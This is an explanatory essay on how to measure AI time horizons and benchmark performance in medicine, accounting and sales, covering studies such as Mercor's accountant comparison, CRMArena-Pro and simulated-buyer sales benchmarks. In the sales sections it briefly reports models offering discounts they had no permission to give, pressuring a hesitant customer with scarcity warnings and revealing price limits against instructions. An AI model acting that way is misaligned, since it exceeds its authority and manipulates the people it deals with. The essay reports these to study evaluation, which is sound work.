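An e-consult about an invented patient would avoid most HIPAA problems. For example, a primary care doctor could ask an endocrinologist why a 61-year-old woman has high blood calcium and what to do about it.

The files include the doctor's question, three years of visit notes and blood tests, a medication list and a bone scan from another hospital. The agent or specialist also gets a working copy of a record system that accepts orders. The patient's parathyroid hormone, which should be low when calcium is high, is normal. She takes a thiazide diuretic, a blood pressure drug that can raise calcium. The bone scan shows osteoporosis, which the visit notes don't mention.

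A reply passes only if it does all of the following:

- names an overactive parathyroid gland as the most likely cause
- recommends replacing the diuretic and then repeating the blood tests
- orders a urine test to help rule out an inherited condition that rarely needs treatment
- finds the osteoporosis and explains that it would justify seeing a surgeon if the diagnosis is confirmed
- contains no advice that could cause serious harm.

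Code can check that the orders are in the system. Three endocrinologists grade everything else without being told whether a human or an AI wrote each reply, and the majority decides. Minor style or formatting faults don't affect the result.

Five other endocrinologists, each with at least three years in practice, provide the times. They work at their normal pace with their usual references but no AI, while software records active time from opening the record to sending the reply. A three-hour limit should be generous if the task takes about 40 minutes, an estimate a pilot could check. At $250 an hour, five 40-minute attempts would cost about $830.

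Unlike the lawyers in the earlier example, the doctors can't revise a failed reply, because in practice another doctor might act on it immediately. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for replies that pass, and the builder should also publish how many failed and whether any were dangerous. Changing the drug, the test results or the scan would produce new versions of the case. These would be too similar to count as independent tasks when estimating a horizon, but they would help show how often a system repeats the same dangerous mistake.

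## What happened when licensed accountants were timed against AI models?

In a comparison Mercor published in October 2026, twelve licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four month-end tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed without a mistake. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, while the model took at most ten minutes. This is one of the most direct tests so far of AI against professionals on the same work, but it doesn't give a time horizon. METR's method bases a task's length on the times of people who succeed, and no accountant appears to have got everything right.

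### The Mercor study

The 12 participants in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) were all certified public accountants. Barton calls them junior, but they had about five and a half years' experience on average, slightly more than METR's software contractors. They worked on simplified versions of tasks from *APEX-Accounting*, Mercor's benchmark set in invented companies. Each task required them to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

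| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants. The models scored perfectly on their own, which left no room for improvement, so Barton compared them with unaided accountants instead. Models overtook the accountants quickly. GPT-4o scored near zero on these tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Some cheaper models still score below the accountants.

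The 49-fold difference in cost per criterion arises because the model's attempts cost about an eighteenth as much as the accountants' and met 2.7 times as many criteria. Barton values the accountants' time at the median US wage for the job, which is less than a contractor would charge, but the model's cost doesn't include anyone checking its work. If the tasks had about 14 criteria each, as in the full benchmark, the model cost about $3 per task. Half an hour of review by an accountant earning $40 an hour would add $20.

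### How much do the scores say about accountants?

The tasks were unusually hard for one person working alone. Mercor designed them to defeat AI models, and over time they acquired hidden requirements that built on one another. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants' average of 37% falls between the two, so unusual carelessness probably isn't the main reason for their low scores.

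Designing the tasks to defeat models should have put the models at a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain their perfect scores. But it does make 37% a poor guide to how accurate accountants are at work. The participants had no history with the company and no colleagues to ask, so they couldn't find out how it had treated an odd payment last month, as someone closing a familiar company's books could. One task author considered the traps realistic and said "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

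The scoring matters because one overlooked number could make many later answers wrong. Suppose a rubric has 14 criteria, and an accountant misses a bill that feeds into eight later totals. The accountant loses nine criteria and scores 36%. Many accounting exams would instead give credit for later totals that are right apart from the first mistake, which would raise the score to 93%. The reconciliation is wrong either way, but 93% better describes how much of the work the accountant could do.

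The sample is also very small. Claude's 20 perfect attempts cover only four tasks, and a model that could do half of all such tasks would still have a 6% chance of being able to do all four. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who study how accountants use AI, have registered a much larger experiment, *Human + AI in Accounting*. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants for tasks such as reconciling accounts, some with AI assistance. The control group's completion times and scores could provide much better baselines if the researchers publish them.

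Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read the result, because it sells access to the kind of experts who build benchmark tasks. Barton argues that leading benchmarks should move on to work that was previously impossible or too expensive, and says that some tasks already take many experts tens of hours to build.

The post's title says that AI "now outperforms junior accountants", but its text limits the claim to medium-length, well-defined tasks. The narrower claim fits the evidence, at least for these four tasks. Barton says the results don't make accountants replaceable, because the study left out work such as talking to clients. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* concludes that high scores on similar benchmarks would mean professionals delegate more work to AI, but would not imply end-to-end automation.

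### How long is a task that nobody passes?

METR has had the same problem with many HCAST tasks. There are several ways to assign a length to such a task, and they can give very different answers. Suppose four accountants attempt the same task and submit their work after 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 hours. They score 0%, 20%, 45% and 85% respectively, an average of about 38%.

| Rule | Length of the task |
| --- | --- |
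| Require a perfect score and average the successful times | No result |
| Average all the times and ignore the scores | 1.7 hours |
| Set the pass mark at the average score | 2.4 hours |
| Treat each failure as a minimum time | At least 2.5 hours |
| Set the pass mark at 80% | 3 hours |
| Have a colleague review the best attempt for an hour, then allow half an hour for corrections | 4.5 hours, if the result passes |

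The longest of these times is 2.6 times the shortest. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's newest measurements, that difference equals about five months of AI progress.

Lowering the pass mark would be the easiest remedy, but an AI system could then get credit for work no firm could use, such as a bank reconciliation that is 38% right. METR uses the average human score as its threshold on RE-Bench, which makes sense for research problems where a better score is always worth something.

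Treating failures as minimum times uses all the data, but with no successes it can give only a lower limit on the average completion time. If the task took 2.5 hours on average and people were equally likely to finish at any moment, there would be only a 5% chance of no success in 7.5 hours of work. The method's weakness is that it assumes people who fail would eventually succeed if they kept going. These accountants presumably stopped because they thought they had finished, and more time doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a number is missing.

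A team baseline is closer to how firms work, since someone usually reviews the books before anyone relies on them. It can also raise the chance of a pass. If a task has four traps and each accountant spots any given trap 70% of the time, one accountant finds all four 24% of the time, while two who work independently and combine their findings catch them all 69% of the time, using twice the hours. The improvement would be smaller if the same traps fooled both people. The builder should count everyone's hours and shouldn't compare the resulting horizon directly with one based on individuals.

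Before changing the rule, a builder should try more experienced people. Benchek and colleagues had independent experts redo 20 of the *APEX-Accounting* tasks, and the experts' answers matched the official ones on 19. Experience alone probably can't explain the gap between that result and the 37% average on simplified tasks. The check was meant to find faulty tasks, so it may not have counted the experts' own mistakes, and the experts may have had more time. But if Mercor recorded their hours, it may already have 19 successful human baselines.

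A task can be a fair test even if no one passes it alone. *MBABench-2.0* has no human baseline and relies partly on reference solutions to show that its standard is attainable. Such evidence is enough for a benchmark that reports percentages. A suite that reports time horizons should list separately the tasks that no one passes alone, because dropping them would hide some of the work where AI has the greatest advantage.

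*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) had similar difficulties. Auditors completed some audit workpapers without AI, but they completed too few, and their experience varied too much, to give an overall human accuracy figure, so the paper reports only approximate times. The auditors' reviews suggested that workpapers with lower scores would take longer to correct. If that is confirmed, builders of task suites could measure how long a supervisor needs to fix a failed attempt and add that to the task's length.

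### The full benchmark is much harder

Models fail most of the full *APEX-Accounting* tasks. In July 2026, the best model on the original 160 tasks, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria but fully passed only 9.5% of tasks on a typical attempt. No model passed more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts. For 58% of tasks, none of the nine models succeeded even once.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows that by late November Gemini 4 Argon led, meeting 71.5% of criteria. The fifth-placed model scored 67.1%, and Opus 5 isn't in the top five. Mercor has cut the benchmark to 100 tasks, and its grader now penalises models for hedging across several answers, so better models don't account for all of the rise from 56.4%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

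Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by July's three leading models and attributed none of the failures to tool use. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. In one case, Fable 5 found the right documents about a $15,000 donation that could be spent only with the donor's written permission. It then treated a report from the charity's own programme director as that permission and released the money.

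The cost advantage is also smaller on the full tasks. With a limit of $50 per task, Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per attempt, or roughly $4.30 for each criterion it met. That is about 20 times Opus 5's cost per criterion in the accountant study, but less than half the accountants' $10.35. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored within four percentage points of Fable 5 for $5.25 per attempt.

### Problems the client didn't ask about

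Accountants are also paid to notice things, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026) tests this skill with 50 assignments in areas such as family tax, partnerships and estates. Surge AI, which like Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers, gives agents a client's request and a median of 30 files per assignment. The files can be untidy, such as a photograph of a handwritten receipt.

In one assignment, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. She can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but she could lose the exclusion if the sale slips past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus found it every time. In another assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates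 only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, where it may owe tax.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best pass rate, at 10.8%. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of a task's criteria, so a single miss fails any task with fewer than 20 criteria. Finance tasks from the same family of benchmarks are also difficult. The best of 30 model configurations in *DAYJOB* (2026) passed 23.9% of attempts.

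Surge AI doesn't report how long tax advisers take or how many would pass. Timing them would need care, because an adviser who overlooks the August deadline will finish sooner than one who finds it. The rubric also has to specify which unrequested points are essential. Most advisers would probably include the deadline, but they might disagree about whether to raise the client's estate plan.

Mercor removed tasks from *APEX-Accounting* in which the right response is to ask a question, but TaxLab, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, is built around them. Agents must work out what information is missing from a tax return, ask a simulated taxpayer for it and complete the forms. Strong models' remaining errors are concentrated in a few areas. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs is 5.2 times its average.

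### Keeping the books for a year

Most of these tests stop after one month, but a company's books carry forward, so January's mistakes become part of February's opening balances. Penrose's AccountingBench (2025) tested models on a year of data from a real software company. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' balances. Later, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*.

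Those figures are for 2025 models, and current ones are much better at one-month tasks. But small monthly error rates still add up. A system with a 95% chance of closing each month correctly has a 54% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need a monthly success rate above 99%.

A missing payment should be found quickly, when someone compares the next bank statement with the ledger. But an expense in the wrong category doesn't change the bank balance, so it may go unnoticed all year, and similar bills may be categorized the same way.

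A final score can't show which kind of error caused a failure. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders. If the ledger ends up wrong, the agent may have miscalculated one line, or skipped one and matched every later line to the wrong record. Even if the agent were 99.99% accurate per line and no error affected later lines, it would have only a 14% chance of getting all 20,000 right.

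A suite could separate these effects by running the same year twice, once with the agent carrying its own balances forward and once with it starting each month from the correct balances. Any extra error in the first run would come from accumulation.

Unlike processing 20,000 similar invoices, closing the books every month for a year also fits METR's idea of a long task, because each month depends on the one before. If the first close took an accountant five hours and the other 11 took three hours each, the whole year would take 38 hours. Three baselines of the full year at $100 an hour would cost about $11,400. Such tests would help judge products already on sale. *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the bookkeeping company Pilot says its AI can perform the full scope of bookkeeping and financial reporting.

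### Why accounting is the easiest field to check

Many accounting tasks produce a number that can be checked against several independent records. Cash in the ledger has to match the bank statement, and the amount customers owe has to match their unpaid invoices. A lawyer's memo or a doctor's treatment plan has few checks like these, and the result of a sales call depends on the buyer.

Experts agree more often as a result. When three accountants marked the same *APEX-Accounting* answers, any two agreed on a criterion 92.8% of the time, compared with roughly 55% to 75% for the physicians in HealthBench. An inexpensive open-weight model matched the accountants' majority verdict 97.1% of the time. Since expert grading is the largest recurring cost of a suite, accounting may also be the cheapest of the four fields to keep testing new models in. Part of this agreement comes from the choice of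 tasks, however, because *APEX-Accounting* leaves out tax and audit work and limits each criterion to one fact or judgment.

Books can also balance and still be wrong. The law firm's books would balance whether the $23,500 in misclassified fees described earlier was recorded as an expense or as an asset. Other entries have no exact answer. One good accountant might expect 3% of customers' unpaid bills never to be paid, another might expect 5%, and both could defend their estimates. A suite can avoid the disagreement by including a company policy that sets the rate at 4%, but then it tests whether the accountant or agent follows instructions. To test judgment, the rubric should accept a range of estimates and require reasons that fit the company's history.

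The accounting concept of materiality could help set the pass mark. An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, and auditors often start with a threshold of around 5% of pre-tax profit. A suite could allow errors below that threshold in estimates but require bank reconciliations to match to the cent, because two much larger mistakes may nearly cancel out and leave a difference of only $40.

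## Can selling be tested without real buyers?

A salesperson's desk work needs only files, so builders can time and grade it much as they do accounting. Persuading someone to buy is harder to test because it takes another person. AI models can play the buyer cheaply, but they seem too easy to persuade, and no published study appears to show that they buy what real customers would. Experiments on real customers are more convincing, but they measure conversion, the share of contacts that end in a sale, and often need thousands of contacts to detect a difference.

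### Why a sale has no clear length

Suppose a salesperson sells scheduling software to a chain of dental practices. The salesperson spends an hour on research, three hours on calls, six hours on a proposal and two hours on emails, for a total of 12 hours over five months. Most of the five months is spent waiting for the chain's next budget. A time horizon would use the 12 hours of active work, but those hours are a poor measure of how hard the sale was. Another customer might have agreed after one call, and a third might have refused after 40 hours of work because a rival cut its price.

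Timing only successful attempts, as METR does, would bias the average, because it would mostly exclude buyers who are hard to persuade. Also, unlike three accountants closing the same books, three salespeople can't attempt the same sale, because the buyer remembers the first pitch.

| Part of the job | Needs a counterpart? | What a grader can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researching a possible customer | No | Facts and sources, as of a fixed date |
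| Qualifying a lead (deciding whether a possible customer is worth pursuing) | No | Whether the decision follows the company's criteria |
| Preparing a quote | No | Prices, discounts and whether the products work together |
| Writing a proposal | No | Required terms, but less so how persuasive it is |
| Updating customer records | No | The records themselves |
| Discovery call, to learn what the buyer needs | Yes | Which facts the seller found out |
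| Negotiation | Yes | The final terms, which also depend on the other side |
| Closing | Yes | Whether the buyer buys |

Sales work that can be done without a buyer suits a timed suite. GDPval's sales tasks are of this kind, but Mercor found that benchmarks cover few sales occupations.

A discovery call is the easiest of the sales conversations to grade. An actor playing the buyer could have a briefing with eight facts, such as the budget, the end date of the current contract and who has to sign, and reveal each one only in answer to a relevant question. To pass, the seller would have to enter at least seven of them correctly in the customer's record and invent none. The task would take perhaps half an hour, though it would test questioning more than persuasion.

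### CRMArena-Pro and its successors

The best-known test of sales desk work comes from Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) fills the systems of two invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, with about 84,000 records. It has 19 kinds of task across sales and customer service, with 100 questions of each kind per company. In one kind of task, the agent assigns a new lead to a salesperson. The agent must find who covers the lead's region, choose the person with the most accepted quotes, and break any tie in favour of whoever has the fewest open leads. Other tasks include checking a quote against the pricing policy and finding mentions of competitors in call transcripts.

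In the single-turn version, the agent gets all the instructions at once. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.3% for the consumer company and 54.1% for the business one. In the multi-turn version, another model plays a user who reveals information gradually, and Gemini's scores fell to 30.0% and 35.1%. In nine of the 20 failures the researchers examined, Gemini hadn't obtained all the information it needed. These simulated users want an answer to a question, so no task requires the agent to persuade anyone.

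The benchmark also includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as those for another customer's details or unpublished pricing strategy. Gemini refused 0.4% of these without specific instructions and 24.2% when told to protect confidential information, but its score on ordinary customer questions then fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Such leaks would be especially costly in sales, since a buyer who learns the largest discount available has little reason to accept a smaller one.

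Twenty professionals who used Salesforce several times a day each had 45 minutes to try five questions. They were asked to judge how realistic the systems were, and Huang and colleagues don't appear to report their times or scores. The limit averages nine minutes per question, but that isn't a measured time, since some people may have finished early and others may not have finished at all.

Recent scores on CRMArena-Pro are scarce. *CRMWeaver* (2025) trained a small open-weight model for this kind of work and raised its scores from about 20% to 55.6% for the company that sells to businesses and 57.1% for the one that sells to consumers. Newer results mostly come from other Salesforce benchmarks. In *Salesforce Koa* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each passed 91% of 97 tasks from five roles, including a junior sales role.

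The largest successor, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, December 2026), has 555 tasks in nine areas of business. It tested 16 systems, which passed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. The benchmark checks what an agent did to the records as well as what it told the customer. In one attempt, an agent processed a $15.50 order twice. Its reply looked right, and only the doubled loyalty points in the customer's record revealed the error. Only 18 of the tasks are about sales. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18, but a model with a true success rate of 85% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. None of these successors appears to report human times either.

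### How simulated buyers are built

Other benchmarks do test persuasion, with a model playing the customer. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English for selling financial products and consumer goods. Each simulated buyer has an age, a job, a city, needs and one of five levels of resistance. The model under test has up to 20 rounds to make the sale. Half its score depends on how willing the buyer seems to buy at the end, and half on how well it sold, such as whether it resolved objections and agreed on a specific next step.

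General-purpose models play buyers poorly. GPT-4o slipped into the salesperson's role in 17.4% of its turns, so the researchers trained a model, CustomerLM, to play the buyer, using more than 8,000 sales conversations. CustomerLM did so in 8.8% of its turns and resisted for longer. Changing the buyer also changed which models seemed to sell best. Across 15 models, scores with the two buyers correlated at 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English.

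With GPT-4o as the buyer, human salespeople with at least a year's experience scored 6.33 out of 10 in Chinese, while the best models scored 6.74. A model could be better than a person at persuading another model without being better at persuading people.

Simulated buyers also fail to penalize some tactics that could backfire with real ones. Su and colleagues found that models sometimes offered discounts they had no permission to give. A simulated buyer never gets an invoice, so the test can't show what happens when the discount turns out not to exist. In another case, a customer asked for time to think, and the seller responded with a limited-time offer and warnings about scarcity. CustomerLM went from polite delay to refusal, while GPT-4o stayed polite, so a test using GPT-4o as the buyer would have missed the harm done by the pressure.

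In negotiation, similarly, an agent could look very skilled because its counterpart gives away its limit. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), older OpenAI models playing sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. Some models' deals drifted to that minimum, $225,000, whether the model was buying or selling. People settled at about $230,000, midway between the two sides' limits.

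Simulated buyers can be easy to win over, even when they are designed to resist. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja and Reddy, 2026) had models try to sell smartphones to 12 kinds of resistant buyer, and Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, made a sale in 70.7% of conversations. The rate for real people who chat with an online shop is closer to one in ten.

### Do simulated customers behave like people?

The best checks of simulated customers come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, the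 best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult retail tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the simulator moved success rates by up to nine percentage points. A builder therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

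Neither study settles the question for sales, because the tasks were about service and the people in the first study were playing a role. As with simulated patients, someone with nothing at stake may behave differently from a real buyer. A stronger test would use real sales conversations with known outcomes and give a simulator only what the seller knew about the buyer at the start. The simulator should buy about as often as the real customers did, and less often in the cases where the real customer didn't buy.

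Simulations of long sales are even further from being valid. Su and colleagues allowed up to two follow-up attempts after a refusal, but they acknowledge that real business sales involve contacts days or weeks apart, through several channels. A designer can tell a simulated buyer that three weeks have passed, but its budget won't have changed and no colleague will have raised an objection unless the designer writes in those events.

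Another option is to have people grade recorded calls. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven evaluators scored calls without knowing whether the seller was human. The AI matched human sellers at introducing itself and explaining the product but was worse at handling objections and closing. A revised version narrowed the gap. This method can identify weak skills, but graders may give a high score to a call that would not persuade a real buyer.

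### What happened with real customers

The largest set of field experiments comes from a cross-border online retail platform. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024. The biggest gain in sales came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. It raised conversion by 1.3 percentage points from a base of about 6%. The control group was told that no help was available, so much of the gain may come from having any help at all. In a further comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though this result was only weakly significant.

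*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested an AI sales agent called Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The sites randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to an agent built on GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools, or to no agent. Twenty sites also had human chat staff.

| AI use | Compared with | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail platform's chatbot | Message that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | Sales up 16.3% |
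| Retail platform's search | Basic translation of searches | 1.8 million shoppers | Sales up 2.9% |
| Retail platform's phone notifications | Messages written by staff | 13.7 million shoppers | Sales up 1.6%, not significant |
| Javo | No agent | 8.2 million visitors | Revenue per visitor up 10.0% |
| Javo | GPT-5.2 agent | 911,500 visitors who chatted | Conversion up 21.6% |
| Javo | Human chat staff | 93,000 visitors who chatted | 11.26% against 11.20%, not significant |

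Javo cost $0.06 per conversation and the human staff cost $3.40. The comparison with people is the most relevant one here, but the evidence comes from Tannenbaum, who founded the company that sells Javo. The study had no public registration or independent statistical review. The paper gives two margins, 7% and 10%, for how far Javo could fall short and still count as no worse than people. The result meets both, since the confidence interval for the relative difference runs from −5% to +6%.

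Revenue per visitor was reportedly 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Together, these figures imply that adding the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%. That is hard to accept, since 92% of visitors never used the chat window.

Tannenbaum's study is a rare case where the same models were tested with both simulated and real buyers. Javo beat GPT-5.2 both with CustomerLM as the buyer and on the live sites. That is encouraging for simulation, but the result covers only one pair of models, and the maker of one of them ran the tests.

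Sales can also depend heavily on whether customers know they are talking to an AI. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals that Tannenbaum cites, undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. Javo identified itself as an AI and still roughly matched people, so the effect of disclosure may have shrunk since 2019 or depend on the product.

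### Is conversion a better measure than a time horizon?

For conversations with buyers, conversion is the better measure. It needs no rubric, since the customer decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a company can compare AI with people by assigning leads to each at random. The difficulty is the number of contacts. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

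n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

contacts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two conversion rates.

| Conversion in one group | Conversion in the other | Contacts needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.2% | 80,700 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 20% | 38% | 96 |

A salesperson who makes 50 calls a day would need about six and a half years to make 80,700. Websites reach such numbers easily, which helps explain why the largest experiments are in online retail. Even when conversion rates are high, experiments often need larger samples than researchers have. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI shopping experiment with about 400 people per group, 33.1% of one group and 38.7% of another kept the book they had selected. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and by the formula, detecting it reliably would have taken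 about 1,150 people per group.

Revenue is even noisier, because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Among 13.7 million shoppers, Fang and colleagues found that AI-written notifications raised conversion by 3% from a base of about 0.16%, but they detected no significant change in sales.

A raw conversion rate also doesn't carry over between companies, because it depends on the product, the price and how interested the contacts already were. The ratio of AI conversion to human conversion on randomly assigned leads is more useful. For Javo and the chat staff, it was about 1.005. Such a ratio should come with figures for returns, cancellations and complaints, since an agent can raise conversion by misleading people. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no increase.

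For large business deals, most companies can't measure even the ratio. A firm that pursues 200 deals a year and wins 20% of them could split them into two groups of 100, but it would reliably detect an AI agent's effect only if the agent raised the win rate to almost 38%. The firm could instead count booked meetings, which are more frequent and come sooner, but an agent can book many meetings with people who will never buy.

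## Do time horizons mean the same thing outside software?

Time horizons probably don't mean the same thing outside software. In software, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, which makes a 50% horizon informative. In the largest study of other work, success falls so slowly that the same data give a 50% horizon of 100 hours or a fraction of a second, depending on how good the work has to be. It is still unclear how much of this difference comes from the work itself and how much from how the study measured it.

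### 60,000 ratings of AI work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group, tested 41 language models on 6,648 O*NET tasks. The researchers first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excluded mostly physical work. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task statement into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. In one, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. A much longer task is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

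The raters, recruited through Prolific, had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater saw five models' answers to the same scenario, without being told that AI had written them, and scored each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits as minimally sufficient, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, but no one was timed doing it. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the 60,845 ratings were for tasks estimated at 25 hours or more.

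Across all models, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. When success falls steeply with task length, models go quickly from almost always failing at day-long tasks to almost always succeeding, which is the crashing wave in the study's title. When it falls slowly, as it does here, models improve a little at a time on tasks of every length, which is the rising tide. Models released in 2025 did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

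The slope differs between job families, O*NET's broad groups of occupations. The table gives each family's slope with its 95% margin of error. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long, and the last column converts it into percentage points at that family's success rate.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope | Effect of a tenfold longer task |
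| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 ± 0.39 | About +2 points |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 ± 0.14 | About −1 point |
| Business and financial | 5,925 | 55.6% | −0.18 ± 0.12 | About −4 points |
| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% | −0.18 ± 0.16 | About −4 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 ± 0.12 | About −7 points |
| All 22 families | 60,845 | 60.0% | −0.27 ± 0.03 | About −7 points |

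Legal work has the lowest success rate of the 22 families. Its 600 ratings, at five per scenario, cover only 120 scenarios, too few to show whether longer legal tasks are slightly harder for AI, slightly easier or neither. Healthcare has a much larger sample, and its slope of success rate against task length is close to zero and clearly flatter than the average.

### What a flat slope does to a horizon

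For minimally sufficient work, the fitted curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

In the earlier worked example, the log-odds fell by 2 for each tenfold increase in length, and success dropped from 88% on 12-minute tasks to 12% on 20-hour tasks. On the MIT curve, success drops from 67% to 55% over the same range. The next table is calculated from the paper's coefficients for all 41 models combined.

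| Standard | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally sufficient | 63% | 57% | 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker | 53% | 46% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 29% | 25% | 0.2 seconds |

Moving from "sufficient" to "average" lowers the success rate by about ten points but makes the horizon almost 40 times shorter. Models rarely produced superior work on tasks of any length, so the 0.2 seconds is meaningless as a task length. The 100 hours is near the upper end of the data, since only about 1% of the tasks took longer than 120 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. For minimally sufficient work, the 80% horizon is under three seconds, whereas METR's 80% horizons are only four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons.

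Small measurement errors have similar effects. If raters were five points too generous, the 50% horizon would come out 5.5 times too long, compared with 26% too long on the steeper curve from the worked example. In the study, some raters saw the five answers in a fixed order and others in a random order. Both groups' curves give a success rate of about 63% on one-hour tasks, but the 50% horizon is 30 hours for the fixed-order group and 165 hours for the random-order group.

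Doubling times are just as fragile. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task that leading models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That is faster than the 3.6 months Faisal reports for METR's newest measurements, even though the log-odds of success rose by only 0.41 a year. Growth in task length depends on this gain divided by the slope of the success curve, which is 0.31 for leading models and implies 22-fold growth each year. With a slope of 2, the same gain would lengthen the horizon by 60% a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. For August 2025, the curve for leading models implies a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work, compared with METR's software horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out that month.

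Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to track success rates. On tasks of about an hour and a half, leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, success rates on most of the study's tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030. That projection depends on the curve keeping its shape at high success rates, where the study has little data.

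### Why might the curve be so flat?

Two possible explanations can largely be set aside. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which might have made its slope look steeper. But when Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope hardly changed, from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling 41 models of different strengths could also have flattened the MIT curve, but the curves for individual models are mostly just as flat. (Pooling does seem to matter in METR's data, where the average slope for a single model is about −2.)

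Noisy time estimates are a more serious possibility. If raters often mistake one-hour tasks for ten-hour tasks, the two groups get mixed together and their success rates look more alike. The standard formula for this effect, with all durations on a logarithmic scale, is approximately:

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true durations ÷ variance of reported durations)

Mertens and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the reported durations. They needed a median error of 5.5 times to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, and they consider an error that large implausible. But their simulation assumes the reported durations are correct. If those durations already contain the errors, the true durations vary less than the reported ones, and by the formula a median error of about 2.4 times would be enough.

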